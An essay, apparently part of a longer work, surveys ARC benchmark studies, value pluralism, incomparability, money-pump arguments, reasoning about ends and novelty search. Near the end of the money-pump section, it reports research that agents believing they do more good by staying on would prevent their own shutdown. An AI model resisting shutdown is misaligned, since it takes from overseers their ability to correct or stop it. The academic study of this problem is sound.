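*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five models on more of what someone who understands a puzzle's rule should be able to do. Besides solving the puzzle in the usual way, the models had to write a program for its rule, judge whether five examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of the original ARC puzzles they attempted, but passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

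Some of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The change in ranking is more informative. MiniMax M2.5 solved more puzzles than Kimi K2.5 (73% against 63%), but Kimi passed all five tests almost twice as often (39% against 21%). At least in these models, then, forming a rule well enough to solve a puzzle is a partly separate skill from grasping it well enough to use it in other ways.

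The models also contradicted themselves. Sometimes a model wrote a program that worked on all of a puzzle's examples, but the model got one of the other tests on that puzzle wrong. On the original puzzles, about four in five of those wrong answers conflicted with the model's own program. Each test began in a fresh conversation, so the model could not see its earlier program and had to infer the rule again. It may have failed to apply a rule it already had, or it may have formed a different rule the second time and applied that one correctly. The models also ran mostly at low effort, and stronger ones have appeared since.

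Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles around the same 16 concepts, each with ten test grids instead of one or a few. The best of the freely downloadable models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. They conclude that models struggle to apply a rule consistently. That is right for most puzzles, but if the successes had been spread randomly across the grids, the model would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles. So for a sizeable minority of puzzles, it seems to have found a rule that works for all ten grids.

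Mondorf and colleagues also examined the model's internal representations of the puzzles. They measured how often puzzles with the same label lay closer together than puzzles with different labels, where chance would be 50%. The figure reached 73% when puzzles were labelled by the operation they required, such as recolouring, moving or removing objects, compared with 64.5% at the same layer of the model when they were labelled by the designers' concepts. A puzzle about recolouring what is inside a box therefore tended to lie nearer to other puzzles about recolouring than to other puzzles about boxes.

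This is to be expected if a task selects the abstractions that serve it, because the solver has to produce a changed grid but never has to say what the puzzle was about. The pattern was even stronger in a small model that the researchers trained only to produce these grids, at 86% for operations and 71% for concepts. The figure for concepts is partly a by-product of the figure for operations, since half of the 16 concepts, such as copying and counting, are themselves operations. Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the models rely on these groupings when they solve a puzzle. No one has measured whether people would also start to group such puzzles by operation if they had to solve 1,600 of them.

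## Can varied human ends be put on one scale?

People want many things for their own sake, including friendship, knowledge, freedom and music. If all of these could be placed on one scale, an optimiser could pursue them together by always choosing the action with the highest expected total. If they can't, some human choices have no highest total, and the view of intelligence as skill at maximising doesn't fit those choices.

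### Conflicting values

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none of which reduces to the others. Its best-known defender, the British historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, argued in his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty" that human ends are many and that some of them conflict. Someone may be right to give up some freedom to reduce inequality, but Berlin insisted that they lose freedom and gain something else, and that we shouldn't disguise the loss by calling the result a higher kind of freedom.

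Conflict alone doesn't show that values lack a common scale. A household that must choose between spending on food and on heating can still work out which it needs more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls pluralism the most obvious argument for incommensurability, but accepts that one doesn't entail the other. Belief in a single value doesn't guarantee a common scale either. Ruth Chang's *Introduction* (1997) to a collection on the subject points out that pleasures differ in kind as well as amount, so even someone who valued only pleasure might be unable to rank lying in the sun against hearing good news.

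Chang also distinguishes two meanings of "no common scale". One is that there is no common unit, so nobody could say that one act is morally better than another by 2.34 units. The other is that the options can't be ranked at all, which Chang calls incomparability. The lack of a unit is no great problem for a maximiser, who can pick the top option on a ranked list without knowing how far it is above the next. To challenge maximising, a pluralist has to show that some options can't be ranked.

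### The small-improvement argument

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Suppose that the legal job pays £60,000 a year, and that an otherwise identical one pays £61,000. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Neither the £60,000 legal career nor the musical career is better than the other.
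2. The £61,000 legal career is better than the £60,000 one.
3. The £61,000 legal career is not better than the musical career, because an extra £1,000 doesn't settle a choice like this.
4. If the £60,000 legal career and the musical career were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the £61,000 legal career would be better than the musical one.
5. The £60,000 legal career and the musical career are therefore not equally good, and neither is better.

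The reasoning is valid, so critics have to explain away the judgements in steps 1 and 3. One possible explanation is that one career is better, but the person can't tell which because she doesn't know how either life would turn out. This is clearly true of many hard choices, but it is less convincing as an explanation of all of them, because people often stay torn after learning a great deal about both options.

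Another explanation is vagueness. Whether a man with thinning hair is bald may have no definite answer, even after somebody counts his hairs. The philosopher John Broome thinks "better" has borderline cases too. On his view, it is neither true nor false that law is better than music for this person, whereas Raz thinks it is false.

Chang (2002) argues that two careers can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. *The possibility of parity* proposes a fourth relation, "on a par", alongside better, worse and equally good. The main argument for it starts with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, but they don't seem exactly equal either. Mozart is obviously more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary terrible artist, so those two are comparable. We can then imagine a row of artists, each slightly better than the last, that runs from Talentlessi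 to Michelangelo. If one artist in the row is comparable with Mozart, such a small improvement surely can't make the next one incomparable with him. If so, Mozart is comparable with everyone in the row, including Michelangelo.

This argument resembles a well-known fallacy. Losing a single hair never seems to make a man bald, but losing enough of them does. Small steps could add up to incomparability in the same way. Still, Chang's idea explains why we can say a lot about how Mozart compares with Michelangelo even though we can't rank one above the other.

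If ignorance is the right explanation, a full ranking exists and a maximiser only has to estimate it. If the careers are on a par or incomparable, no numbers can express how they compare, because one number is always greater than, less than or equal to another.

### What the example does to a maximiser

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. The conditions apply to sure outcomes and to lotteries, options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities.

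| Condition | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z |
| Independence | If it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when the rest of the lottery is the same |
| Continuity | If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a lottery between X and Z is better than Y if X is likely enough, and worse than Y if Z is likely enough |

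The chooser's preferences between careers violate completeness. If the £60,000 legal career and the musical career both had a utility of 10, the better-paid legal career would have more than 10, so she would have to prefer it to music, but she doesn't. If the first two careers had different utilities, she would have to prefer one of them from the start, and she doesn't do that either. Philosophers call this a preferential gap.

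Someone who has to choose between two options and picks at random may have a gap in her preferences rather than be indifferent. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, distinguishes the two by testing whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. If she is indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills, one more bill in either pot will settle it. If she can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, an extra dollar with the egg probably won't.

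Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted completeness. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) quotes their remark that it is "very dubious" whether the idealisation is appropriate. It also quotes the mathematician Robert Aumann, who in 1962 found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal of how people should choose.

### A set of utility functions

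Preferences with gaps still have a mathematical description, which uses several utility functions instead of one. The agent likes X at least as much as Y if, and only if, every function in the set gives X at least as high a number. In this example, one function gives more weight to security and the other gives more to artistic work:

| | Security function | Art function |
|---|---|---|
| Law at £60,000 | 10 | 6 |
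| Law at £61,000 | 10.1 | 6.1 |
| Law at £100,000 | 14 | 10 |
| Music | 7 | 9 |

Both functions rank the £61,000 legal career above the £60,000 one, so she prefers it. They differ on whether either legal career is better than music, so she has no preference between music and law at those salaries. Both rank law at £100,000 above music, so a large enough raise settles the choice. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) notes that sometimes the decision-maker really is several agents, each with its own utility function. One example is a couple who will move house only if both want to.

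Such a set can also guide choices under risk. Suppose our chooser must pick one of two envelopes, and a coin toss decides which career she gets. The red envelope gives her law at £61,000 on heads and music with an extra £1,000 a year on tails. The blue envelope gives her music on heads and law at £60,000 on tails. If £1,000 adds 0.1 to either career on both functions, the red envelope has an expected utility of (10.1 + 7.1)/2 = 8.6 on the security function, and the blue one has (7 + 10)/2 = 8.5. On the art function, red has 7.6 and blue has 7.5. Red has the higher expected utility on both functions, so she should take it.

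Yet however the coin lands, she won't prefer what red gives her to what blue would have given her. If it lands heads, for example, she gets law at £61,000 instead of music. The philosopher Caspar Hare, who devised a puzzle of this kind in 2010, thinks we should take the improved option anyway. There is still little consensus, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but Hare's answer seems right because red offers the same chance of each career with more money.

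Gaps don't have to leave anyone unable to choose, either. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished between choosing an option that is at least as good as every alternative and one that is no worse than any alternative. Law at £61,000 and music both pass the second, weaker test, so our chooser can reasonably take either. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) likewise concludes that such examples need not threaten rational choice, and arguably do so only if preferences are complete. If our chooser had no gaps, she would have to be indifferent between music and each of the two legal careers while preferring one of those careers to the other, which breaks transitivity.

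Chang considers incomparability a more serious problem. She argues that if a judge couldn't compare two pianists' musical talent, nothing about their talent could justify giving the prize to one of them. This argument is persuasive for a competition with one standard, but less so for a choice of career, where nobody has agreed in advance to choose the better option.

### Many goods in one utility function

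A defender of maximising can accept nearly everything Berlin said about the variety of human ends. A utility function only has to give higher numbers to the combinations of goods that the agent prefers, however many goods they include. It doesn't have to measure pleasure, money or any other ingredient that those goods share.

Suppose a man divides ten free hours a week between his friends and his music, and his utility is the hours with friends multiplied by the hours of music. Spending all ten hours with friends gives him a utility of 10 × 0 = 0, spending nine gives 9 × 1 = 9, and an equal split gives 5 × 5 = 25. He maximises one number, but he cares about both goods and would never give up either completely. His utility function can also change with his circumstances, for instance by giving friends more weight when one of them is ill.

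This reply refutes the argument that people can't be maximisers because they care about many things, but it doesn't answer the small-improvement argument. The man's function gives an exact rate of exchange between friends and music at every point, while the person choosing a career seems to have no such rate. The dispute therefore depends on whether a sensible agent could leave such gaps in its preferences or would have a reason to fill them.

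### The money pump

The usual reason for filling gaps in an agent's ranking is that they can lead the agent to lose something it values. In Chang's example, a woman has a cup of hot tea and can't rank it against coffee.

1. You offer her coffee for her hot tea. She doesn't prefer the tea, so she may accept.
2. You then offer her a cup of cooler tea for the coffee. She can't rank those either, so she may accept again.
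3. She now has cooler tea, although she prefers hot tea and could have kept it.

Philosophers call this scheme a money pump, because a trader could repeat it and charge a little each time. This version is weak, since nothing in her preferences makes her accept either trade. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) therefore constructs one that is meant to leave her no choice. Here is a version with small payments, none large enough to settle the choice between tea and coffee. She starts with tea and knows all four offers in advance.

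| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay 10p and the trader will leave | Tea, 10p poorer | Offer 2 |
| 2. Pay 20p and the trader will leave | Tea, 20p poorer | Offer 3 |
| 3. Swap the tea for coffee | Coffee | Offer 4 |
| 4. Swap the tea for coffee and pay 10p | Coffee, 10p poorer | Tea |

Gustafsson assumes that, as a precaution, she avoids a later choice if it might leave her with something worse than she can have now and can't leave her with anything better. She works backwards from offer 4, where she might go either way. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her with coffee and 10p less, which is worse than the coffee she could have at once, so she would accept offer 3. That makes offer 2 a choice between coffee and tea with 20p less, and again she might go either way. Refusing offer 1 could therefore cost her 20p and couldn't get her anything she prefers to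 tea with 10p less. So she pays the 10p, although she could have kept her tea for nothing by refusing all four offers.

### Thornley's answer

Thornley replies that an agent can keep its gaps and avoid the loss if it never chooses an option that is worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. A woman who has given up hot tea for coffee will then refuse the cooler tea. In Gustafsson's version, a woman who has refused free coffee won't later pay 10p for it. She knows this in advance, so she has no reason to fear offer 4 or to pay the trader to leave.

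The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes made her act against her preferences. Thornley proves that it never does, provided her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down hot tea, and the policy now forbids cooler tea and leaves only water, which she likes even less. Then she must also prefer hot tea to water, so cooler tea and water are both worse than what she gave up. She would have foreseen this and kept the hot tea, so she could never have reached that choice.

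Without foresight, she could reach it. If the trader surprised her with a choice between cooler tea and water, the policy would forbid both. Thornley responds that such a loss is due to her ignorance and doesn't reveal a fault in her preferences.

Similar ideas apply to career changes. Someone who moves from law to music, then to a slightly worse legal job, and so on, could end up much worse off through choices that each seemed reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome's solution is that choosing law over music also commits her to choosing law over any worse musical career, unless she disowns her earlier decision. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) reach the more general result that behaviour can be safe from money pumps even if it meets none of the standard conditions of consistency.

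### Objections to the policy

Gustafsson objects that the policy gives weight to a sunk cost. Once the hot tea is gone, it shouldn't affect the choice between coffee and cooler tea. Suppose two customers with the same preferences each hold a coffee and are offered cooler tea, but only one of them had hot tea earlier. The policy forbids the swap to just one of them, although their remaining options are identical. Gustafsson grants that a customer may stick to her plan, but can't see why abandoning it would be irrational when she doesn't prefer the plan to the alternative.

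This is a good objection to the claim that rationality requires the policy. It is weaker against Thornley, who needs only the claim that an agent can follow the policy and has a reason to. The tea drinker doesn't prefer the cooler tea, so she loses nothing by refusing it. A habit of refusing such offers also protects her from loss, which is a good enough reason to break a tie.

Another objection is that the policy in effect completes the woman's preferences. Once she has swapped hot tea for coffee, she will always refuse to trade the coffee for cooler tea, just as if she preferred coffee. But this applies only to options worse than those she has turned down, and it depends on her history. The customer who never had hot tea might still accept the trade. No single utility function over drinks predicts both responses, because it would have to rank coffee above cooler tea for one customer but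 not for the other. One could instead define a function over whole histories, so that "cooler tea after giving up hot tea" counts as a separate outcome. But almost any behaviour maximises some function of that kind, so calling her a maximiser would tell us very little about her.

Thornley challenges an argument from AI safety that a sufficiently advanced AI must act as an expected-utility maximiser because any other agent would be open to avoidable losses. If the policy works, that conclusion doesn't follow. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they can't repair the argument. Designers might even want an AI's preferences to have gaps. Commenting online as EJT, Thornley notes that a useful AI must prefer some plans to others. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can't lack a preference between being shut down and each of two plans when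 it prefers one plan to the other. This is the small-improvement argument again, with shutdown in place of the musical career. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), such a preference could matter because, under conditions that Thornley set out in 2024, agents that think they can do more good by staying on will prevent their own shutdown.

### From plural ends to plural intelligence

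Even if Berlin and Raz are right that no single scale ranks everything people live for, it doesn't follow that intelligence is many abilities. People use literacy to read contracts, prayers and letters from friends, and we can find out who reads best without deciding how law, worship and friendship compare. A general ability to learn and reason could likewise serve incommensurable ends.

To close this gap, the pluralist must add that different ends call for different abilities, and that people who are strong in some are not reliably strong in the others. Incommensurability would then matter, because calculating a total score requires weighting the abilities, much as Legg and Hutter's formula requires weighting environments. If a barrister has more of the abilities that law requires and a clarinettist has more of those that music requires, their overall ranking depends on how much each end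 counts. If nothing determines those weights, there is no answer to which of them is more intelligent overall.

One possible reason to accept the premise is that the abstractions a mind forms depend partly on its ends, so skill with a lawyer's concepts might not carry over to a musician's. But many concepts are useful for almost any end, and people who are strong in one of the mental abilities psychologists test tend to be strong in most of the others, a pattern called the positive manifold. The premise is easier to defend for comparisons between people and AI systems, because a machine can have some strengths without the others that usually accompany them in people.

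## Does intelligence include working out what to aim at?

Legg and Hutter's formula scores an agent on the reward it collects, and somebody else decides what earns the reward. People often have to decide for themselves what is worth pursuing, and some seem to do it better than others. If that takes intelligence, a score for success at given goals leaves out part of intelligence. Philosophers disagree about whether we can use reason to criticise our ends or only our choice of means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* lists this dispute among the main problems of the field.

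### Hume's slave and Aristotle's clever man

The classic case that reason works out only the means to our ends comes from Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will* in the *Treatise of Human Nature*. On his account, reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and the total would not move him if he wanted nothing. Learning that one thing causes another won't move him either if he is indifferent to both. So reason can't start an action by itself. It can't stop one either, because only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason can't produce an impulse. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

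A desire can still rest on a mistake. I may long for a fruit because I think it's delicious, and if you convince me that it isn't, the longing stops. But if someone makes no mistake about the facts or the means, Hume thought his desires could not be contrary to reason, even if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger. Such a person could be as intelligent as anyone else. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a similar claim about machines.

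Aristotle thought intelligence involved more than finding means to an end. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguished cleverness, the ability to reach whatever goal one has set, from practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about the good life in general and not just about health or strength. A clever bad man may calculate correctly, get what he was after, and find that he has got himself a great evil. *"Superintelligence" as Caricature* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that what Bostrom calls intelligence, roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, is really Aristotle's cleverness. That seems right, and Bostrom could accept it, since he was only saying how he would use the word "intelligence".

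Two of Aristotle's remarks suggest that practical wisdom is a separate ability. He observed that young people can become excellent mathematicians but that no young person has practical wisdom, because it takes long experience of particular cases. This is weak evidence, since a large vocabulary also takes years to acquire, and vocabulary scores correlate well with other mental tests. His other remark, that what is good for people differs from what is good for fish and so what counts as practically wise differs too, is more useful to a pluralist. He was willing to credit some animals with practical wisdom because they show foresight about their own lives. On this view, a person and a fish could both have practical wisdom, but we could hardly measure theirs on the same scale.

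Aristotle also held that nobody can have practical wisdom without being good, because wickedness deceives people about what is worth aiming at. So a defender of the single-capacity view can reply that the clever bad man lacks goodness, not intelligence. Aristotle also wrote that virtue makes us aim at the right mark while practical wisdom makes us take the right means, which sounds rather like Hume. If upbringing and character set our ends, reasoning may have little to do with them.

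### Making a vague end definite

Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, tries to remove the difficulty by distinguishing two ways a thing can serve an end. It can cause the end, as a cloak causes warmth, or it can be part of the end. When Aristotle limits deliberation to what serves an end, Wiggins takes him to include both. On this reading, working out what an end consists of is partly an intellectual problem.

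Suppose that a nurse retires at sixty and wants a good retirement.

1. She thinks of travelling, because that is what her colleagues did. Then she remembers which holidays she enjoyed. On all of them she went walking with her sister, and the hotels bored her.
2. Her sister can no longer walk far, and a year abroad would mean hardly seeing her.
3. She asks herself what she will miss about work. It isn't the ward so much as showing trainees what to look out for.
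4. She decides that a good retirement, for her, means teaching two days a week and a regular day out with her sister, somewhere flat.
5. Only now can she look for means, such as a college that needs teachers and a bus that goes to the coast.

The teaching is part of a good retirement. It doesn't cause one that comes later, the way a cloak causes warmth. Steps 1 to 4 also took thought, and she could have thought badly and booked the year abroad.

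In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, the philosopher Henry Richardson asks how anyone can do this without being arbitrary, given that a person's other ends bear on the answer and may conflict. The nurse's choice isn't arbitrary, because it fits both what she has learned about herself and her wish to stay close to her sister. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* describes a related kind of reasoning, in which someone learns what the things she wants are really like, finds them incompatible, and so has a reason to revise her desires.

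A Humean will answer that the nurse liked teaching and her sister's company all along, and discovered which activities would satisfy her. That account fits steps 1 to 3, but it fits step 4 less well if her existing desires would have suited several different retirements about equally. She would then have to decide what to care about, with no further fact about her desires to discover. Aurel Kolnai, a Hungarian-born philosopher, argued in "Deliberation is of Ends" (1962) that serious deliberation is mostly like this. He thought that we weigh ends against one another, and that choosing means is often the easier, more technical part.

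The American philosopher John Dewey objected to separating the choice of ends from the choice of means. He called the aims that guide us while we act "ends-in-view", and thought we should revise them as we learn what they involve. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he borrowed a comic story from Charles Lamb, in which villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They like it so much that they keep building houses and burning them down with pigs inside. Dewey argued that if an end had its value regardless of the means, this would not be absurd, because the villagers get the pork they wanted. Hume could say that they also wanted houses, so the story shows a clash between two desires. But villagers who reconsider roast pork because they have to burn down houses to get it are still thinking about what to aim at, as well as how to get it.

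Richardson takes seriously the suspicion that an ultimate end is a philosopher's invention that ordinary people don't bother to deliberate about, and tries to answer it with examples. The nurse reasoned about what a good life would contain but never asked whether to have one, and most people may go no further than that.

### Coming to care about something new

The nurse already cared about teaching. People also come to care about things they used to be indifferent to, and it is harder to see how reasoning could guide that change. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to appreciate classical music. She doesn't appreciate it yet, so what music lovers hear in it can't be her reason for listening. She may have to promise herself a reward for sitting through a symphony, but she isn't there just for the grade.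 Callard thinks the student acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a value she grasps only in part and expects to understand better later. If she succeeds, she will see that her earlier reasons were inadequate.

L. A. Paul is more doubtful that people can choose such changes rationally in the usual way. *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences that teach us something we could not have learned otherwise and also change what we care about. Having a first child is her best-known example. Suppose we could write down how a woman values each outcome, before and after:

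| | Life without a child | Life with a child |
|---|---|---|
| By her values now | 8 | 5 |
| By her values as a parent | 3 | 9 |

She should stay childless according to her present values but have the child according to her later ones. The formula for expected utility works with either row, but it doesn't determine which row she should use. Paul adds that she can't fill in the table herself, because she doesn't know what being a parent would be like for her. She could rely on surveys of other parents, but Paul thinks this would mean setting aside her own point of view on one of the most personal choices of her life. Paul suggests that we base such choices partly on whether we want to discover who we would become.

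Surveys can help more than Paul allows. People who have never had an operation sensibly ask others what recovery was like. But even a perfect survey would only fill in the numbers, and the two rows would still conflict.

### Is there a deeper desire?

A Humean can say that some deeper desire stays fixed through each change and guides it. Perhaps the student wants to be cultured and the woman wants to be happy. Hume mentioned a calm desire, the "general appetite to good", that people easily mistake for reason. On this view, the student resembles the man who stops wanting the fruit, because her aim stays the same and she changes her mind about what will satisfy it.

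We can test this by offering substitutes. If the student really wants admiration, she should be just as happy with a short course on how to talk impressively about symphonies. If she wants pleasure, a pill that gives her the same amount should do. Some students would accept, and Hume would be right about them. Someone like Callard's student would refuse both. The Humean could then say that her deeper desire is to care about whatever is worth caring about. That may be true, but this desire would fit chess or gardening just as well, so it can't have guided her to music, and she still had to work out whether music was worth the trouble.

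The deeper desire is therefore either too specific to fit everyone or so general that it gives hardly any guidance. A utility function over whole histories has the same weakness.

A simpler Humean answer is that ends change without any reasoning. People who drink coffee every morning come to like it, and we don't credit their intelligence for this. Some of the student's progress may be similar, but she can also make mistakes that a teacher can correct, such as hearing a long development section as aimless repetition. Hume could class these as mistakes about facts. He could still defend the claim that nobody sets out to change without wanting something. But much of the work may lie in finding out what a vague want amounts to, so it doesn't follow that intelligence is only the ability to find means.

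None of this shows whether people who are good at working out what to aim at are also good at mental tests. If they are, this skill could be one more ability that correlates with the others.

### Ends that nobody can foresee

The view that human ends are unpredictable draws on Karl Popper, who argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can foresee. For example, anyone who had predicted the theory of relativity in 1850, in enough detail to state it, would have discovered it then. Popper held that the same limit applies to a calculating machine predicting its own future results.

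The argument doesn't apply directly to ends, because someone can predict a desire without having it, whereas predicting a theory in full means already having the theory. An eight-year-old boy can correctly predict that he will one day want to kiss somebody, and still find the idea revolting. His parents can predict it even more confidently, because they have been through that change themselves.

Popper's argument applies to ends indirectly, since many ends depend on ideas. People in 1700 could have foreseen that others would go on wanting new music, but not that some would devote their lives to jazz, because nobody yet had the ideas needed to describe it. So the argument supports only the claim that we can't foresee in detail ends that depend on ideas nobody has had yet. Ends such as food, company and the respect of others were as predictable in 1700 as they are now.

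Even this limited claim doesn't clearly favour pluralism about intelligence. A creature whose ends never change can manage with a specialised ability for each, as the desert ant does, but one that can't foresee its ends has more use for abilities that will serve ends it doesn't have yet, most obviously a general capacity to learn.

### Screwdrivers and coconuts

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, take unpredictability much further and conclude that no algorithm could have general intelligence. They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment offers to a creature with goals. A step affords climbing, for instance. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

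1. A general intelligence has to find new uses for things, as when somebody stops a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window.
3. One use doesn't follow from another. If you know only that an engine block makes a good paperweight, you can't deduce that its corners will crack coconuts.
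4. An algorithm can only deduce things from the categories and rules it starts with.
5. So an algorithm can't find uses that are truly new.

They add that an algorithm can't want anything, because nothing matters to it the way things matter to an organism. An organism has to keep building and repairing itself, so some things are good or bad for it, and it can choose its goals accordingly.

Step 2 is plausible for everyday purposes, though Bugbee, in *The Consequences of Metaphysics*, finds that Kauffman's earlier arguments for a similar claim about evolution do not succeed. The problem is in what comes after step 2. Nobody can list all the prime numbers, but a short program can test any number. Likewise, a robot doesn't need a list of uses if it can estimate how hard, heavy and sharp each object in the room is and simulate a coconut hitting it.

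Roli and colleagues would say that this robot succeeds only because its designers gave it information about hardness and sharpness. Without that, it could push the engine block around at random with no way to tell whether it was getting closer, because the steps towards a solution may not look like progress. But people don't start from nothing either. They are born with a sense of touch and soon expect hard things to break brittle ones. If a use is "truly new" only when it doesn't depend on anything the finder started with, it is not clear that people ever find one.

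Other researchers treat the discovery of uses as something a machine could do. *Developing Intelligent Robots that Grasp Affordance* holds that an insight into a new use must be computable from stored experience. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (2025) proposes a model in which a chair affords sitting whether or not anybody notices. A creature infers possible actions from limited evidence, then picks the one with the best predicted result. Neither paper proves that computation is enough, but both show that the process can be described without a list of uses, as a commenter points out in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*. Another commenter there answers the complaint that an algorithm's outputs don't arise from its own internal history by arguing that a language model's weights, learned in training, are such a history.

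Roli and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They accept that a deep-learning system can find patterns nobody told it about, but reply that its designers choose what it optimises. This is true, although people didn't choose hunger or curiosity either. They also concede that it may be impossible to tell a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent by observation, but defend their account by arguing that it explains more, including how organisms repair themselves. However, no test of intelligence could detect a difference that never shows in behaviour.

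Later results have weakened the part of the argument about insight. Roli and colleagues gave mathematical discovery as an example of thinking that no algorithm captures, and GPT-6 Astra has since solved nearly all of the hardest problems in FrontierMath. In ARC-AGI-3, the best models also worked out the unstated goals of unfamiliar games. The part about wanting is less affected, because people designed those goals and set the models to play. *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a follow-up by Jaeger and colleagues, puts more weight on wanting, arguing that organisms set their own goals through a process that no algorithm fully captures. *Closing the Loop* (2024) replies that Jaeger and colleagues equate computation with what conventional computers do and ignore other kinds.

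### Forming the problem

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's standard definition assumes an agent with a clear boundary, an environment that exists independently of it, and a goal that makes some states better than others. They argue that defining a goal means defining a problem, and that general intelligence starts earlier, when the problem takes shape. They do not claim that there is anything machines cannot do.

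They also argue that a single universal goal could not cover all the others, because any action that served some of them would harm the rest. Opening a door, for example, defeats the goal of keeping it shut. As with the no-free-lunch theorem, an agent can do well only if some goals count for more than others. Something must therefore pick out the goals before the agent can do well at any of them.

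They use "open-ended intelligence" to mean the gradual process through which agents, boundaries and goals come about. One of their examples is a baby learning to talk. At first nothing she utters is clear, and she can hardly be aiming to speak a language she has no idea of, yet she ends up with a language and with things she wants to say in it. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, welcomes this picture as "starkly alternative" to that of the reward-maximisers that worry Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

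The criticism of the definition is sound, since a formula that takes goals as given can't explain where they come from. But it is less clear that the process that produces an agent should count as intelligence. Evolution produced ants, but we don't usually call evolution intelligent for producing them. Weinbaum and Veitas admit that nobody can speak clearly about the concept, which makes it hard to know whether something has open-ended intelligence, or has more of it than something else.

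*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes a more formal way to stop separating intelligence from goals. It measures the ability to complete a wide range of tasks and treats a system's purpose as what the system does, which avoids the question of where a goal is stored. Taken literally, though, this view of purpose makes failure hard to describe, because a clock that runs ten minutes slow would still be fulfilling its purpose.

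### Searching without aiming at the goal

Even someone with a fixed goal may do better by not aiming at it. To get out of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull, you have to push your fingers further in. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) tested this idea with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot. A program kept the networks that scored best, made slightly altered copies of them, and repeated this until a robot reached the goal or the program had tried 250,000 robots.

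In one version, a robot scored more the closer it finished to the goal, measured in a straight line. In the other, called novelty search, it scored more for finishing where few robots had finished before:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is where the robot finished, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest finishing places of other robots, past and present. A robot that got stuck in a corner where many others had finished scored low, while one that reached a corridor where no others had finished scored high, even if the corridor led away from the goal. A third version picked networks at random for comparison.

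| Runs that solved the maze | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze without two of its outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Search for the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average and the search for the goal about 56,000. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and many robots that aimed at the goal ended up in them. To reach the goal, a robot had to move away from it for part of the route, which lowered its score for straight-line distance. Lehman and Stanley found a smaller advantage in a harder task, where simulated two-legged robots learned to walk. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 for the best walkers from the search that rewarded distance.

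The last column of the table shows how much novelty search depended on walls. With two of them gone, robots could score well by heading into empty space in new directions, and they learned nothing about the maze. The result also depended on what counted as new. When the researchers compared robots only by their distance from the goal, rather than by where they finished, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. So novelty search succeeded partly because its designers knew which differences mattered. The search for the goal also used a poor measure of progress. Measuring distance along the corridors would probably have worked much better, but a designer would need to know the route to calculate it.

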